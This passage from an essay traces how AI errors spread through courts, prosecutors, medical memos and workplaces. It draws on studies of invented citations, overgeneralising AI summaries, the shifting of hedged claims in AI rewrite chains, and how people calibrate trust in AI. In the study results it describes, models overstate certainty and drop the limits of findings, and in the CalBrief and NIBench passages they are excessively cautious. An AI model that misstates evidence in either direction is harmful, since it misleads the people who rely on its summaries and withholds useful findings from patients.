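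The error spread further because the opinion carried a court's authority. A federal judge's ruling on a similar dispute was worth citing for the Outlook shareholders, who would have had no use for an intern's research notes. Neals said the outcome avoided irreparable harm. That seems fair for the parties in front of him, but it is less certain for anyone who saved a copy before he removed the opinion from the public record.

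Another federal judge, Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew an order in the same period. According to ABA Journal's *Who or what is to blame*, his temporary restraining order referred to parties, allegations and declarations that did not exist. He at first attributed these only to "clerical errors". The article also quotes a former judge, Shira Scheindlin, as saying that for most judges, law clerks do the research and usually write the first draft, which the judge then edits. A federal judge may therefore rely on AI at second order, through a clerk's draft, even when neither side's lawyer has used it.

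Lawyers checking an opinion can run into the same difficulty as scientists using Google Scholar. When real documents cite invented authorities, databases of case law have to represent those authorities somehow, a problem that UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) examines. It also mentions a 2025 test by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which AI tools built for legal research hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. A lawyer who checks a chatbot's answer with such a tool may get a second wrong answer, though these products have probably changed since the test.

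### Prosecutors and government reports

Two British cases show errors moving through a government body. The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which conducts most criminal prosecutions in England and Wales, also represents foreign authorities seeking extradition. In June 2025 it opposed appeals by two people Romania wanted extradited. The High Court's judgment, *Andreea-Maria Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiolva, Romania*, gives an unusually detailed account of what happened.

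A CPS document of 3 June cited two cases that do not exist. Nine days later, a barrister working for the same side cited both in a second document. The false citations were still in the papers when the court considered whether to let the appeals proceed, and nobody noticed them. The error had clearly passed from the CPS lawyer to the barrister. It may also have passed to the judge who considered the papers, but the judgment does not establish that the judge treated either case as support for anything.

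At some point the barrister realised that the cases were false. The next set of arguments, dated 2 February 2026, left them out with no mention of the earlier citations. The following day, lawyers for the two Romanians wrote to tell the CPS that they could not find the cases. The CPS accepted that AI was the likely source but blamed its lawyer's failure to check the document.

Because the barrister kept silent about the invented cases, they did not spread to new documents, but they remained in two old ones. The other side was already looking into them. The judge who heard the full appeals rejected them for reasons unrelated to the invented cases.

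The second case concerns the prosecution of a boy who was 11 at the time of an alleged rape. In April 2026, a senior prosecutor reviewed the CPS's decision to prosecute him and decided to continue. Her written reasons included three citations of *R v J*, a supposed 2024 Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist. Six days later, the chief prosecutor for the area confirmed her decision. The boy's lawyers did not receive the written reasons until 7 October, and they soon discovered the error.

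The prosecutor explained that she had meant a different case, decided by the House of Lords in 2009. The boy's lawyers answered that her legal points did not appear in that case either. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but concluded that it made no difference, because the issue was whether the principles she had applied were wrong in law. The boy's barrister accepted that several were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected the barrister's criticisms of the others. They dismissed the challenge on 29 October.

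The evidence that AI was involved is weaker than the evidence that the case was invented. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) points out that the judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that it understood the case to have come from an AI summary in an internet search, but the CPS told the newspaper only that the error arose from legal research on the internet. If the Guardian was right, the prosecutor may not have intended to use AI. The error passed from the prosecutor to the chief prosecutor, which put the boy at third order, although nothing shows whether the chief prosecutor read the citation or simply agreed with the result.

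This is the clearest documented government decision whose stated reasons included an invented source. A false citation can accompany a correct rule, so it may not affect the outcome. The judges would have upheld this decision on the same grounds if the prosecutor had deleted all three references to *R v J*. Brian Flanagan, a law professor at Maynooth University, still called it "a serious failure", given the state's power over the person it is prosecuting.

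The effects of errors are harder to trace in government reports than in legal decisions. The best-known example is the Make America Healthy Again report on children's health, which the US government published in 2025. It contained fake citations, and the journal *Science* reported that Trump administration officials played them down. The fake citations passed from one person to another at least once if the people who approved the report had not written its reference list. It is unclear whether they spread any further. Judges have to give reasons that an appeal court can examine, but an official who changes a policy after reading a report rarely states which of its footnotes, if any, influenced the decision. There may therefore be no evidence of whether an invented study affected a policy.

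### Why the known cases are a poor sample

In all the individual cases, someone discovered the error and made it public. This could make short chains look more typical than they are. Suppose that 1,000 errors enter chains of three links, and that the recipient at each link catches 20% of those that remain. The first recipients catch 200, the second 160 and the third 128. Someone who studied the 488 known errors would find that people caught about three-quarters of them at the first or second link, and might decide that the system worked well, because the other 512 would not be in the record.

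The sample also overrepresents errors that are easy to prove. Invented cases dominate the court databases partly because a failed search is simple evidence that a case doesn't exist. The reversed outcomes in the CorMedix opinion were at least as serious, but someone had to read the earlier decisions to find them. A court that missed such a mistake could not report it to Charlotin.

People also find errors where they have a reason to look for them. A wife appealing a ruling, a boy's defence lawyers and a company facing its shareholders all stood to gain from proving a document wrong. In the imaginary hospital, nobody on the committee would gain from discrediting the pharmacist's memo. Zhao and colleagues expect errors to be more common and harder to detect in policy memos and clinical notes, where there is no catalogue of true claims to search. That is plausible, but they measured errors only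 in reference lists.

Even within the courts, coverage is incomplete. Lee told the Guardian that there may be far more cases than he has listed, since the lower courts leave many of their rulings unpublished. Incomplete coverage also makes the rise in the total from 712 to 1,545 hard to interpret. Some of the rise must reflect judges and lawyers who had learned to look, and the databases don't record how many filings anyone checked.

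The record also omits errors that people caught early. Lawyers who look up a chatbot's cases before filing, and delete the invented ones, do not appear in any database. The extradition case would not have appeared either if the barrister had found the error before the first documents went to court. The known cases therefore show that errors can pass one or two links in institutions where checking is part of the job, but not what share of AI errors people catch or how far a typical error spreads.

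A better method is to check a whole body of work, as Zhao and colleagues did with reference lists. The CPS tried this on a small scale after the extradition case. Managers reviewed 78 other cases the same lawyer had handled and found no similar errors. On 3 March 2026 the CPS told the court about the review and its new precautions, and concluded that the risk of another incident was low. Seven weeks later, the senior prosecutor wrote her record citing *R v J*.

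## How findings lose their limits as they are passed on

Most of the recorded cases involve sources that don't exist. A real source can also mislead people if its findings are passed on without their limits. In the imaginary hospital, the trial was real and the pharmacist's memo was nearly right.

### Four changes to a true finding

Suppose the trial report gave its result in full. Outpatients aged 65 to 75, whose doctors tested their kidneys every month, had no more serious side effects than patients on a placebo. The trial was too small to detect rare side effects, and patients on the drug fell slightly more often. Someone restating this can change it in four ways:

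| Change | Trial report | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | Safe with monthly kidney tests | Safe |
| Widened population | Outpatients aged 65 to 75 | Older outpatients |
| Hedged language made firm | No sign of serious side effects in a small trial | The drug is safe |
| Omitted counter-result | Patients fell slightly more often | No mention of falls |

Dropping a condition or widening the population produces an overgeneralised signal, a claim or sign of reliability that people apply to more cases than it holds for. Firmer wording mostly makes people less watchful. A nurse who reads that the drug "appears safe" may report an odd symptom that she would ignore if the protocol called the drug safe. Leaving out the falls is the hardest change to object to, because every sentence that remains is true.

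One sentence can contain several of these changes. A trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide found that either of two doses, taken weekly, controlled young patients' blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on their body mass index. Meta's model LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for this group. The summary kept the population but left out the doses, the 26 weeks and the result on body mass index, and it turned a comparison with a placebo into something close to a recommendation.

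### How often AI summaries overgeneralise

The dulaglutide summary is one of 4,900 that Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected for *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*. Ten models summarised 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full clinical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee counted a conclusion as generalised if it described a whole category without a number ("parental warmth is protective"), used the present tense, or recommended an action. They then compared each summary with its source.

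The newer models, which they tested in March 2025, gave these results on 100 medical abstracts:

| Text | Generalised, plain request | Generalised, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

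The rates overstate the danger, because a change of tense alone counts as broader wording. One abstract reported that coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. That change would harm few readers. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original text had used the broader wording, not whether the evidence justified it.

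The researchers concluded that Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet generalised twice as often as the abstracts did. Its rate of 40% narrowly missed statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's rate of 41% narrowly reached it.

Peters and Chin-Yee compared AI summaries of full articles with the summaries that experts write for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds that an AI summary contained a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times the odds for an expert's summary (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). The difference in frequency would be smaller than the difference in odds. If 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply about 68% for the AI summaries, or about 2.3 times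 as often. The pooled figure covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, whose individual odds ratios ranged from about 2 to about 29.

*Generics in science communication* reports a survey in which AI models rated scientific conclusions and broad, unquantified statements more highly than laypeople and experts did. This may help explain why findings lose their limits. A model that rates "the drug is safe for older patients" as credible as the narrower version may be less likely to keep the narrower one.

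### Whether newer models do better

Those models are now well out of date, and the tests from 2026 measure related errors instead of repeating the same one. The closest is *From 'May' to 'Is'*, in which Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined whether rewriting changes how certain a claim sounds. They took single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports and asked models to paraphrase them, or to rewrite them for a newspaper or a patient. Another model then judged which version sounded more certain, without knowing which was the original. The most capable models they tested from each company did as follows:

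| Model | Science news: certainty changed | Science news: certainty raised | Medical paraphrase: certainty changed | Medical paraphrase: certainty raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 15% | 19% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 32% | 27% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 70% | 50% | 19% | 16% |

When GPT-5.4 changed a scientific claim for a newspaper, it weakened the claim about twice as often as it strengthened it. In the medical paraphrases, however, all three models mostly strengthened claims. Changes were less common when models worked on whole documents. Five smaller models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts and 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports, but Belem and colleagues had not validated that measurement against human judges.

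*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reviews work by Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that AI tools shifted the meaning of texts even when asked only to correct the grammar. A pharmacist who reads the trial herself and writes an accurate memo could therefore still send the committee a distorted version if she has a chatbot tidy it up.

Asking models for accuracy has unpredictable effects. It made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalise more. When Belem and colleagues told models to preserve meaning, add nothing and keep the original certainty, the share of changed claims fell from 64% to 42% for news and from 51% to 40% for paraphrases. In *CalBrief* (2026), a pilot test on 96 conclusions from sets of research papers, an explicit policy for matching claims to evidence made the output consistently too cautious. Excess caution also harms people,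 such as a patient who goes without a useful drug because a memo made solid evidence sound doubtful.

A model can also state a limit and then ignore it. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* gives an example in which GPT-5 was asked whether an operation on the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy. GPT-5 noted that there were no randomised trials but still answered "yes", when the right answer was "no evidence".

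*NIBench* (2026) provides some evidence on a related skill in models from late 2026. AI agents analysed brain-imaging data and judged whether claims were supported, contradicted or undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each got 73% right. Claude was too certain 18 times and too cautious 11 times, while GPT was too certain 7 times and too cautious 22 times. Neither was summarising a text, so these figures don't measure how often either would leave out the age range a finding applies to.

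The 2026 results do not suggest that the problem has gone away. They do weaken the fear that each generation of models exaggerates more than the last, since some current models are too cautious at least as often as they exaggerate. It is still unclear whether models have become better at reporting which population a study covered, because none of these tests measured this directly.

### What survives a hundred AI rewrites

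Ghafouri and Ferrara tested a much longer series of rewrites in *Lost Before Translation* (2026). They gave a text to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash, told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent, and gave the result to a fresh copy of the model with the same instruction. Each chain had 100 of these steps, and they ran each chain 100 times.

One text was a 195-word news story about a city's plan to renovate its libraries, with 26 tracked details. By the end, the story was about 50 words long and kept an average of 8.8 of those details. The city's name survived in every chain, and sums of money and quantities lasted well. Percentages, quotations and hedges disappeared quickly, with half of the hedges gone after one step. Most of the other losses came within the first 20 steps, and asking the model to write a final version for a human reader restored almost none of the lost details.

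In another experiment, ten texts made the same points about artificial sweeteners with different degrees of confidence, from 2.4 to 7.2 on a ten-point scale. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. Tentative texts had become firmer and emphatic ones milder, so a reader at the end could barely tell a speculation from a claim of certainty. Belem and colleagues also found that tentative text became firmer in shorter chains of up to five paraphrases. Claude Haiku 4.5 had made 20% of radiology sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

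Counter-arguments were often lost too. A balanced text on data privacy presented three points of view, and an average of 0.9 survived. When Ghafouri and Ferrara put four arguments about a housing policy into one text, the less persuasive ones lost more of their content than when each was passed on alone. The environmental case for building apartments kept 34% of its content alone and 14% alongside the others. If AI systems treat medical evidence similarly, a slight increase in falls is the sort of result that would be lost next to a headline finding about safety.

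These were chains of AI agents, and the exact rates probably don't apply to chains of people. Few documents go through 100 rewrites, people often forward a text unchanged, and a nurse may know from experience what a memo left out. The instruction to share "the important parts" also encouraged cuts. But people who write protocols and briefings face much the same pressure to be brief. Half of the hedges vanished at the first step, so one AI summary at the start of a human chain could remove them for everyone after it.

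The losses didn't seem to lower readers' opinion of the text. For each type of content, Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people either the original or the version from the end of a chain. Readers found the AI-processed versions more credible and polished, but remembered fewer facts from them.

### The opioid letter

People dropped the limits from findings long before chatbots existed. In January 1980, the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick of Boston University Medical Center. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 of whom had received at least one narcotic. Among patients with no history of addiction, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of new addiction, or about one for every 3,000 people treated. The letter gave no information about how long treatment lasted or about people taking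 the drugs at home.

In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) counted 608 citations of the letter. Other letters the same journal published around that time had a median of 11. Of the 608 articles, 439 (72%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 (81%) did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. One article, quoted by CBS News, described a group of pain patients as "literally at no risk for addiction".

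Porter and Jick's wording made the mistake easy. Their last sentence mentions the use of narcotics in hospitals but concludes that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction". Anyone who quoted only those words would have quoted accurately but still extended the finding beyond hospital patients.

Leung and colleagues believe that the citations contributed to the North American opioid crisis by easing doctors' fears about long-term prescribing. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis*, think it unlikely that the letter alone had a profound effect on care. They seem right, because citations increased after the painkiller OxyContin went on sale in 1995, and in 2007 its manufacturer pleaded guilty to misleading doctors and others about the risk of addiction. Honest misreading and deliberate marketing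 both encouraged prescribing, and citation counts can't separate their effects.

### A claim that grew through citation

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, the neurologist Greenberg (2009) traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, also builds up in and damages the muscles of people with a disease called inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed the claim and mapped the 675 citations they used as support.

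Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported relevant experiments. Four of them, all from one laboratory, supported the claim and received 94% of the 214 citations to this group. The other six, which weakened or contradicted the claim, received 6%. Three of those six covered 35 patients in total. They reported no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres. Two more of the six came from the same laboratory as the supportive papers, and that laboratory never cited one of the two again.

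Tentative claims also came to be stated as fact. One of the original papers suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it as support for stating that the deposits come first. Greenberg found versions of this idea in 27 papers. Of the 37 citations given in support, nine were to papers that didn't mention the timing.

He also followed the citations of a paper that had found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited this contrary result as confirmation. Over the next ten years, those three citations grew into 7,848 citation paths, which are routes from one paper to another through a series of references. That number overstates the spread because paths multiply quickly. A new paper that cites two reviews, each with ten relevant references, adds at least 20. Even so,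 the distortion kept spreading for a decade, while the longest well-documented chain of invented citations has two links.

Greenberg classified most of the citations himself, though a colleague checked 17% of the text. He did not test whether the claim was true. Researchers in other fields have since used his method. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* maps two networks, of 764 and 2,926 documents, for claims about irrigation's share of the world's food and water.

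### Whether people are any better

The opioid letter and the amyloid claim don't give a human error rate to compare with the AI figures, because researchers chose both after suspecting that something had gone wrong. More ordinary samples suggest that people often overgeneralise. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audited papers that evaluate AI and estimated that 52.5% of their abstracts generalised from results for particular models to AI in general.

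Peters and Chin-Yee's study compared model summaries with expert ones. Belem and colleagues compared model rewrites of scientific findings with human-written news reports of the same findings. The news reports changed the certainty of 24% of findings, while the models changed 40% to 75%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because the journalists had more context and, unlike the models, weren't asked to rewrite just one sentence.

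Two smaller studies found no clear gap between AI and human summaries. *Using Large Language Models to Summarize Evidence in Biomedical Articles* reports that AI summaries had about as many errors as human ones and more often assessed the quality of the research. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared experts' summaries of one document on knee rehabilitation with summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0. Small studies can easily miss a real difference, but these used newer models than Peters and Chin-Yee did. A good current model may well match a careful expert on a short summary, and the average person passing on a finding is less expert and less careful than that.

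Even if AI and human summaries had the same error rate, AI would let an organisation circulate many more summaries, with more errors in total. The human annotators in the biomedical study needed about ten minutes to write each summary after reading the paper, and AI removes most of that time. With an AI summary, there may also be nobody who has read the paper and can answer questions about it, as there would be if a person had written the summary.

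Relying on AI can also make errors uniform. Suppose that 100 hospitals each summarise the same ten trials, and that each summary has a 30% chance of omitting the trial's age limit. If pharmacists at each hospital work separately, they will make about 300 mistakes, scattered so that for almost every trial some hospitals have the right version. Anyone who compares two protocols may notice a discrepancy. If every hospital uses one AI system that treats each trial the same way every time, there will still be about 300 mistakes on average, but they will be concentrated in about three trials, which all 100 hospitals will get wrong.

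Real systems are less uniform than that. Models differ a great deal, as Claude and LLaMA did on the medical abstracts, and one model can give different answers to the same request. However, Peters and Chin-Yee found that the overall tendency to generalise stayed stable when they repeated their tests. Uniformity also has an advantage, because a developer who fixes a fault in one model fixes it for every hospital that uses it, which is faster than retraining thousands of pharmacists.

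### Why checking often misses the change

Searching for a source can reveal that it was invented, but if the source is real, the search can make a distorted claim about it look more reliable. A committee member who looks up the pharmacist's trial will find the right drug, a respectable journal and a good result without having checked the age limit.

A summary can match a paper's abstract and still overstate the study's findings. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had an AI model rate how strongly papers stated their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, abstracts tended to make stronger claims than the discussion sections of the same papers.

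People disagree about whether a claim has become more or less certain, even when they can see both versions. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare pairs of texts for certainty, their agreement was about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Readers of a memo could disagree, for example, about whether "appears safe" and "is safe" mean different things.

Checking a paper's references won't reveal contrary results that the paper omits. Someone who followed every reference in a typical paper on beta amyloid would have found the supportive experiments but not the six that conflicted with them, which no review article mentioned. Finding those six required a fresh search of the literature, which is far more work than checking a reference.

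Spitale and Germani (2026) argue in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* that whether readers can recover what a summary leaves out matters more than how much it leaves out. Recovery gets harder along a dependence chain. The pharmacist has the trial report on her screen, while the nurse has only one line of a protocol. Even when the source is easy to check, people may not check it. The opioid letter was five sentences long and stated in the first that its patients were in hospital, yet 491 articles that cited it omitted this.

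## How trust extends beyond the evidence for it

People can apply evidence of reliability too broadly, just as they can a finding. Suppose the pharmacist had asked her AI system about drug interactions for months, and every answer she checked was right. She then gave it a trial to summarise and copied the summary. Her experience was evidence, but about a different task. Similarly, the committee had received years of good memos from her, nearly all of which she had written without AI, and it read the new one with the same confidence.

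### How people judge an AI system from a few answers

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people make this kind of inference, at a time when GPT-4 was among the strongest models. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks, including law, arithmetic and moral reasoning.

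When the researchers picked two questions at random, seeing the answer to one usually didn't change people's estimate for the other. When people did see a connection, it could mislead them. People who saw the model Llama-2 70B correctly track which soccer players had swapped positions became more confident that it would solve a nearly identical puzzle, but it got that one wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then trained a small model to predict people's revisions, and used it to estimate how well people's expectations would match the performance of eight language models. The score is higher when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful of answers that turn out wrong. GPT-4 scored best when right and wrong answers counted equally, but worst when each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one.

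At that setting, GPT-4 scored 0.379, slightly below the 0.392 of the best scorer, a much weaker model called Alpaca. Because wrong answers are weighted so heavily, the score nearly equals people's average doubt about the questions the model got wrong. So people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and Alpaca roughly 61%. Although GPT-4 failed fewer questions, people were no better at guessing which ones it would fail than they were with Alpaca.

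A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still give a higher share of wrong answers in use. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can only do arithmetic, and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user who recognises the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic, and every answer is right. If a user decides that the second model is good at mathematics and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of the answers are wrong.

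People also tend to assume that tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI systems. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested this with school mathematics problems. ChatGPT's success on these problems was unrelated to how hard people found them, but participants still expected it to do worse on the ones people find hard.

In another of their experiments, humans beat the AI on easy problems (78% correct against 66%) but did much worse on hard ones (23% against 66%), so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. After 60 practice choices, with the result shown each time, 34% of participants still gave both kinds of problem to the AI when it had a name and a humanlike manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a neutral black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.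 The assumption may also matter less in other settings, since *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that errors on easy tasks did not put people off significantly more than errors on hard ones.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how far people's opinion of an AI carries over from one task to the next. The 240 participants checked grammar, planned trips and answered questions about pictures, with help from what seemed to be a single AI assistant. The researchers had scripted it to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on trips and 90% on pictures. For every 10 points higher that people rated the AI's accuracy at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points higher at the start of the next. Within a task, they revised their ratings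 only about half as much as the evidence justified.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as a mistake because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since someone new to a system can reasonably learn a little about it from any task. But their participants saw the correct answer after every attempt. A pharmacist who copies a summary usually doesn't find out whether it was right, so her first impression could last much longer.

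Some evidence points the other way. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, found that the students decided how much to trust it task by task, and withdrew trust mainly from actions that were irreversible and visible to others. Such caution might not help the committee, because a draft memo looks private and easy to correct, and the claim becomes hard to withdraw only once it is in a protocol.

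### From trusting Ana to trusting the AI

Call the pharmacist Ana. A committee member who knew about her AI system might reason like this:

1. I have good reason to trust Ana.
2. Ana trusts the AI.
3. So I have good reason to trust what Ana passes on from it.

Trusting Ana means trusting her to do a particular task, and her record with trials and drugs is only weak evidence that she can judge a language model.

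Ana may not trust the AI much either, since people in a hurry copy summaries they doubt. The committee would see the same memo whether or not she trusted the AI.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion follows only if Ana is good at judging whether this AI system is right on this kind of task, and used that judgement here. Her expertise doesn't guarantee this. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research from 2023 in which highly trained consultants became less productive with GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was within its abilities. They also cite a study in which radiologists gained no accuracy from high-quality AI predictions because they gave those predictions the wrong weight.

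Ana's confidence is not much help either. *Workers are lying less about AI—but they've developed a worse habit* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a survey of 2,037 working Americans conducted for WalkMe, a software company. Ninety percent felt confident using AI, but only about 25% said it worked on the first try. A skilled user might truthfully give both answers, but the committee can't learn much from Ana's confidence when nine in ten workers feel the same way.

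Ana can't settle the matter by asking the AI system either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that all the models it tested were overconfident about which tasks they could solve, though newer ones may do better. The committee can probably judge Ana more easily than she can judge the AI. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), people predicted other people's choices much more accurately than an AI system's.

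An invented example shows how much the missing premise matters. Suppose the memos Ana writes from her own reading are right 98% of the time, and the AI's trial summaries are right 80% of the time. If she copies a summary unchecked, the committee should be 80% confident in the memo, however good her record is. If she checks every summary and catches three-quarters of the mistakes, the committee should be 95% confident.

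People can reasonably trust a tool they don't understand if someone has evidence that it works for the task at hand. Patients trust doctors who rely on blood tests, and few of those doctors could explain the chemistry or have tested the equipment, but a laboratory has usually validated the test for the purpose the doctor uses it for. If nobody has tested Ana's AI system on trial summaries, her trust has no such support. A good validation study would let the committee rely on her summaries even if she had little skill at judging AI herself.

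The inference holds when Ana can check the work and does. Suppose she asks the AI to write a small program that calculates doses from patients' weights. She runs it on 50 past patients whose doses she had worked out by hand, and every result matches. Her trust comes from evidence about this program on this task, and she has the expertise to recognise a wrong dose. The committee can reasonably share her trust, but 50 correct results are still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and if all the patients were adults, the results are poor evidence about children.

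Ana's confidence was not justified for the trial summary because it came from questions about drug interactions. Her expertise didn't help her notice the error either. She would have noticed a tenfold overdose because it would have looked absurd, but "older outpatients" is a plausible description of the people in a trial.

### Who loses trust after an error

When people do see a mistake, they seem to hold it against the human adviser. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 participants to play students planning a course schedule with a human adviser. The participants could not check the advice, so they depended on the adviser much as the committee depends on Ana.

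Each participant saw one of six versions of the conversation. In three of them, the student chose valid courses. In the others, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser missed it at first. Depending on the version, the adviser then found the mistake in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check and learned of it that way, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Participants then rated how likely they were to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

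| Who checked the schedule | No mistake | Mistake, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser alone | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| AI, when the adviser asked | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| AI, automatically | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Mistakes also lowered ratings of trust in the adviser. Without AI, the average rating was 85 out of 100 when there was no mistake and 64 when there was one. The drop appeared smaller when AI was involved, but that difference was not statistically significant, and the study was too small to rule out a modest effect.

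Participants who saw the AI assistant catch a mistake did not trust it significantly more than those who saw it with nothing to correct. Kim and colleagues suggest that people hold the human adviser responsible, but they inferred this from the trust ratings and did not ask about responsibility directly. Every correction the AI made was right, so the experiment can't show how people would react to a wrong one.

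The study shows how people react when they watch someone miss a mistake and then see it corrected. It did not test undetected errors, since every participant ended up with a valid schedule. The committee saw no mistake in Ana's memo, so it had no reason to trust her less. If the study's result applies outside the experiment, it also gives advisers a reason to make corrections in private, because an adviser who corrects a mistake in front of a client loses trust that they might have kept by never noticing it.

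### Why people hide their AI use

People may also trust Ana less if she mentions using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested whether people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Trust fell in all 13 experiments, which had more than 5,000 participants in total. In these experiments, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned of AI grading, investors' trust in a firm by 18% when its advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients' trust in a graphic designer by 20% (Ober, 2025, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*).

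Some of this loss of trust may be reasonable. In the invented example above, a committee that learned Ana had copied an AI summary should lower its confidence from 98% to 80%. But trust also fell when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It still fell when disclosure was mandatory.

The reasons people give have more to do with character than accuracy. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, Schilke and Reimann asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen job applicants. The 76 who had concerns answered prompts about different kinds of inappropriateness. Many wrote that this use of AI was unusual, that it seemed insincere, or that the acquaintance was avoiding her own work. Some also worried about mistakes. In an experiment by the software company Atlassian, 961 American workers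 judged identical pieces of writing, and those who learned that AI had helped rated the author as lazier and less principled.

Many workers avoid the penalty by not mentioning that they used AI. Briefly's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* summarises a worldwide survey by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 57% of employees admitted hiding their AI use and presenting its output as their own. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports a figure of 45% from a survey by the company Slingshot. The youngest workers in that survey mostly worried that others would judge them or think they were cutting corners. Older workers more often saw no need to mention it.

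Fear of losing their jobs may make workers more secretive about using AI. *Nobody at work wants to admit they use AI* (Caldwell, 2026) cites an April 2026 survey of American employees in which 62.8% of those anxious about layoffs had never told their manager that AI was doing the work. At companies that had already laid people off, the figure was 74.3%. For some workers, telling a manager would also mean admitting that they broke a rule. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports that 66% of office professionals in another survey had used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit.

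Hiding AI use may be getting less common. In the WalkMe survey, the share of workers who admitted passing off AI work as their own fell from 48.7% in 2025 to 32.5% in 2026. But even the lowest figure in these surveys is about one worker in three. The surveys asked different questions, several came from companies that sell workplace software, and people who hide AI use from their managers may hide it from pollsters too. They also measured mostly what workers tell their bosses, not what they tell the colleague or client who relies on the work.

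### The case for disclosure

Schilke and Reimann found that trust falls most when somebody else exposes the AI use, so hiding it is risky. Suppose that disclosure would reduce the committee's trust in Ana by 20% and exposure would reduce it by 40%. She would then lose less trust on average by hiding her AI use, as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The chance that a missing age limit in a plausible sentence would expose her is probably far lower than that. Most people who say nothing therefore keep the trust that honest users lose every time they disclose.

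When many people hide their use of AI, they also hurt people who don't use it. If the committee suspects that half of its unlabelled memos are unchecked AI summaries, it should be only 89% confident in any of them. That includes memos a pharmacist wrote from her own reading, since she has no easy way to prove that she did the work.

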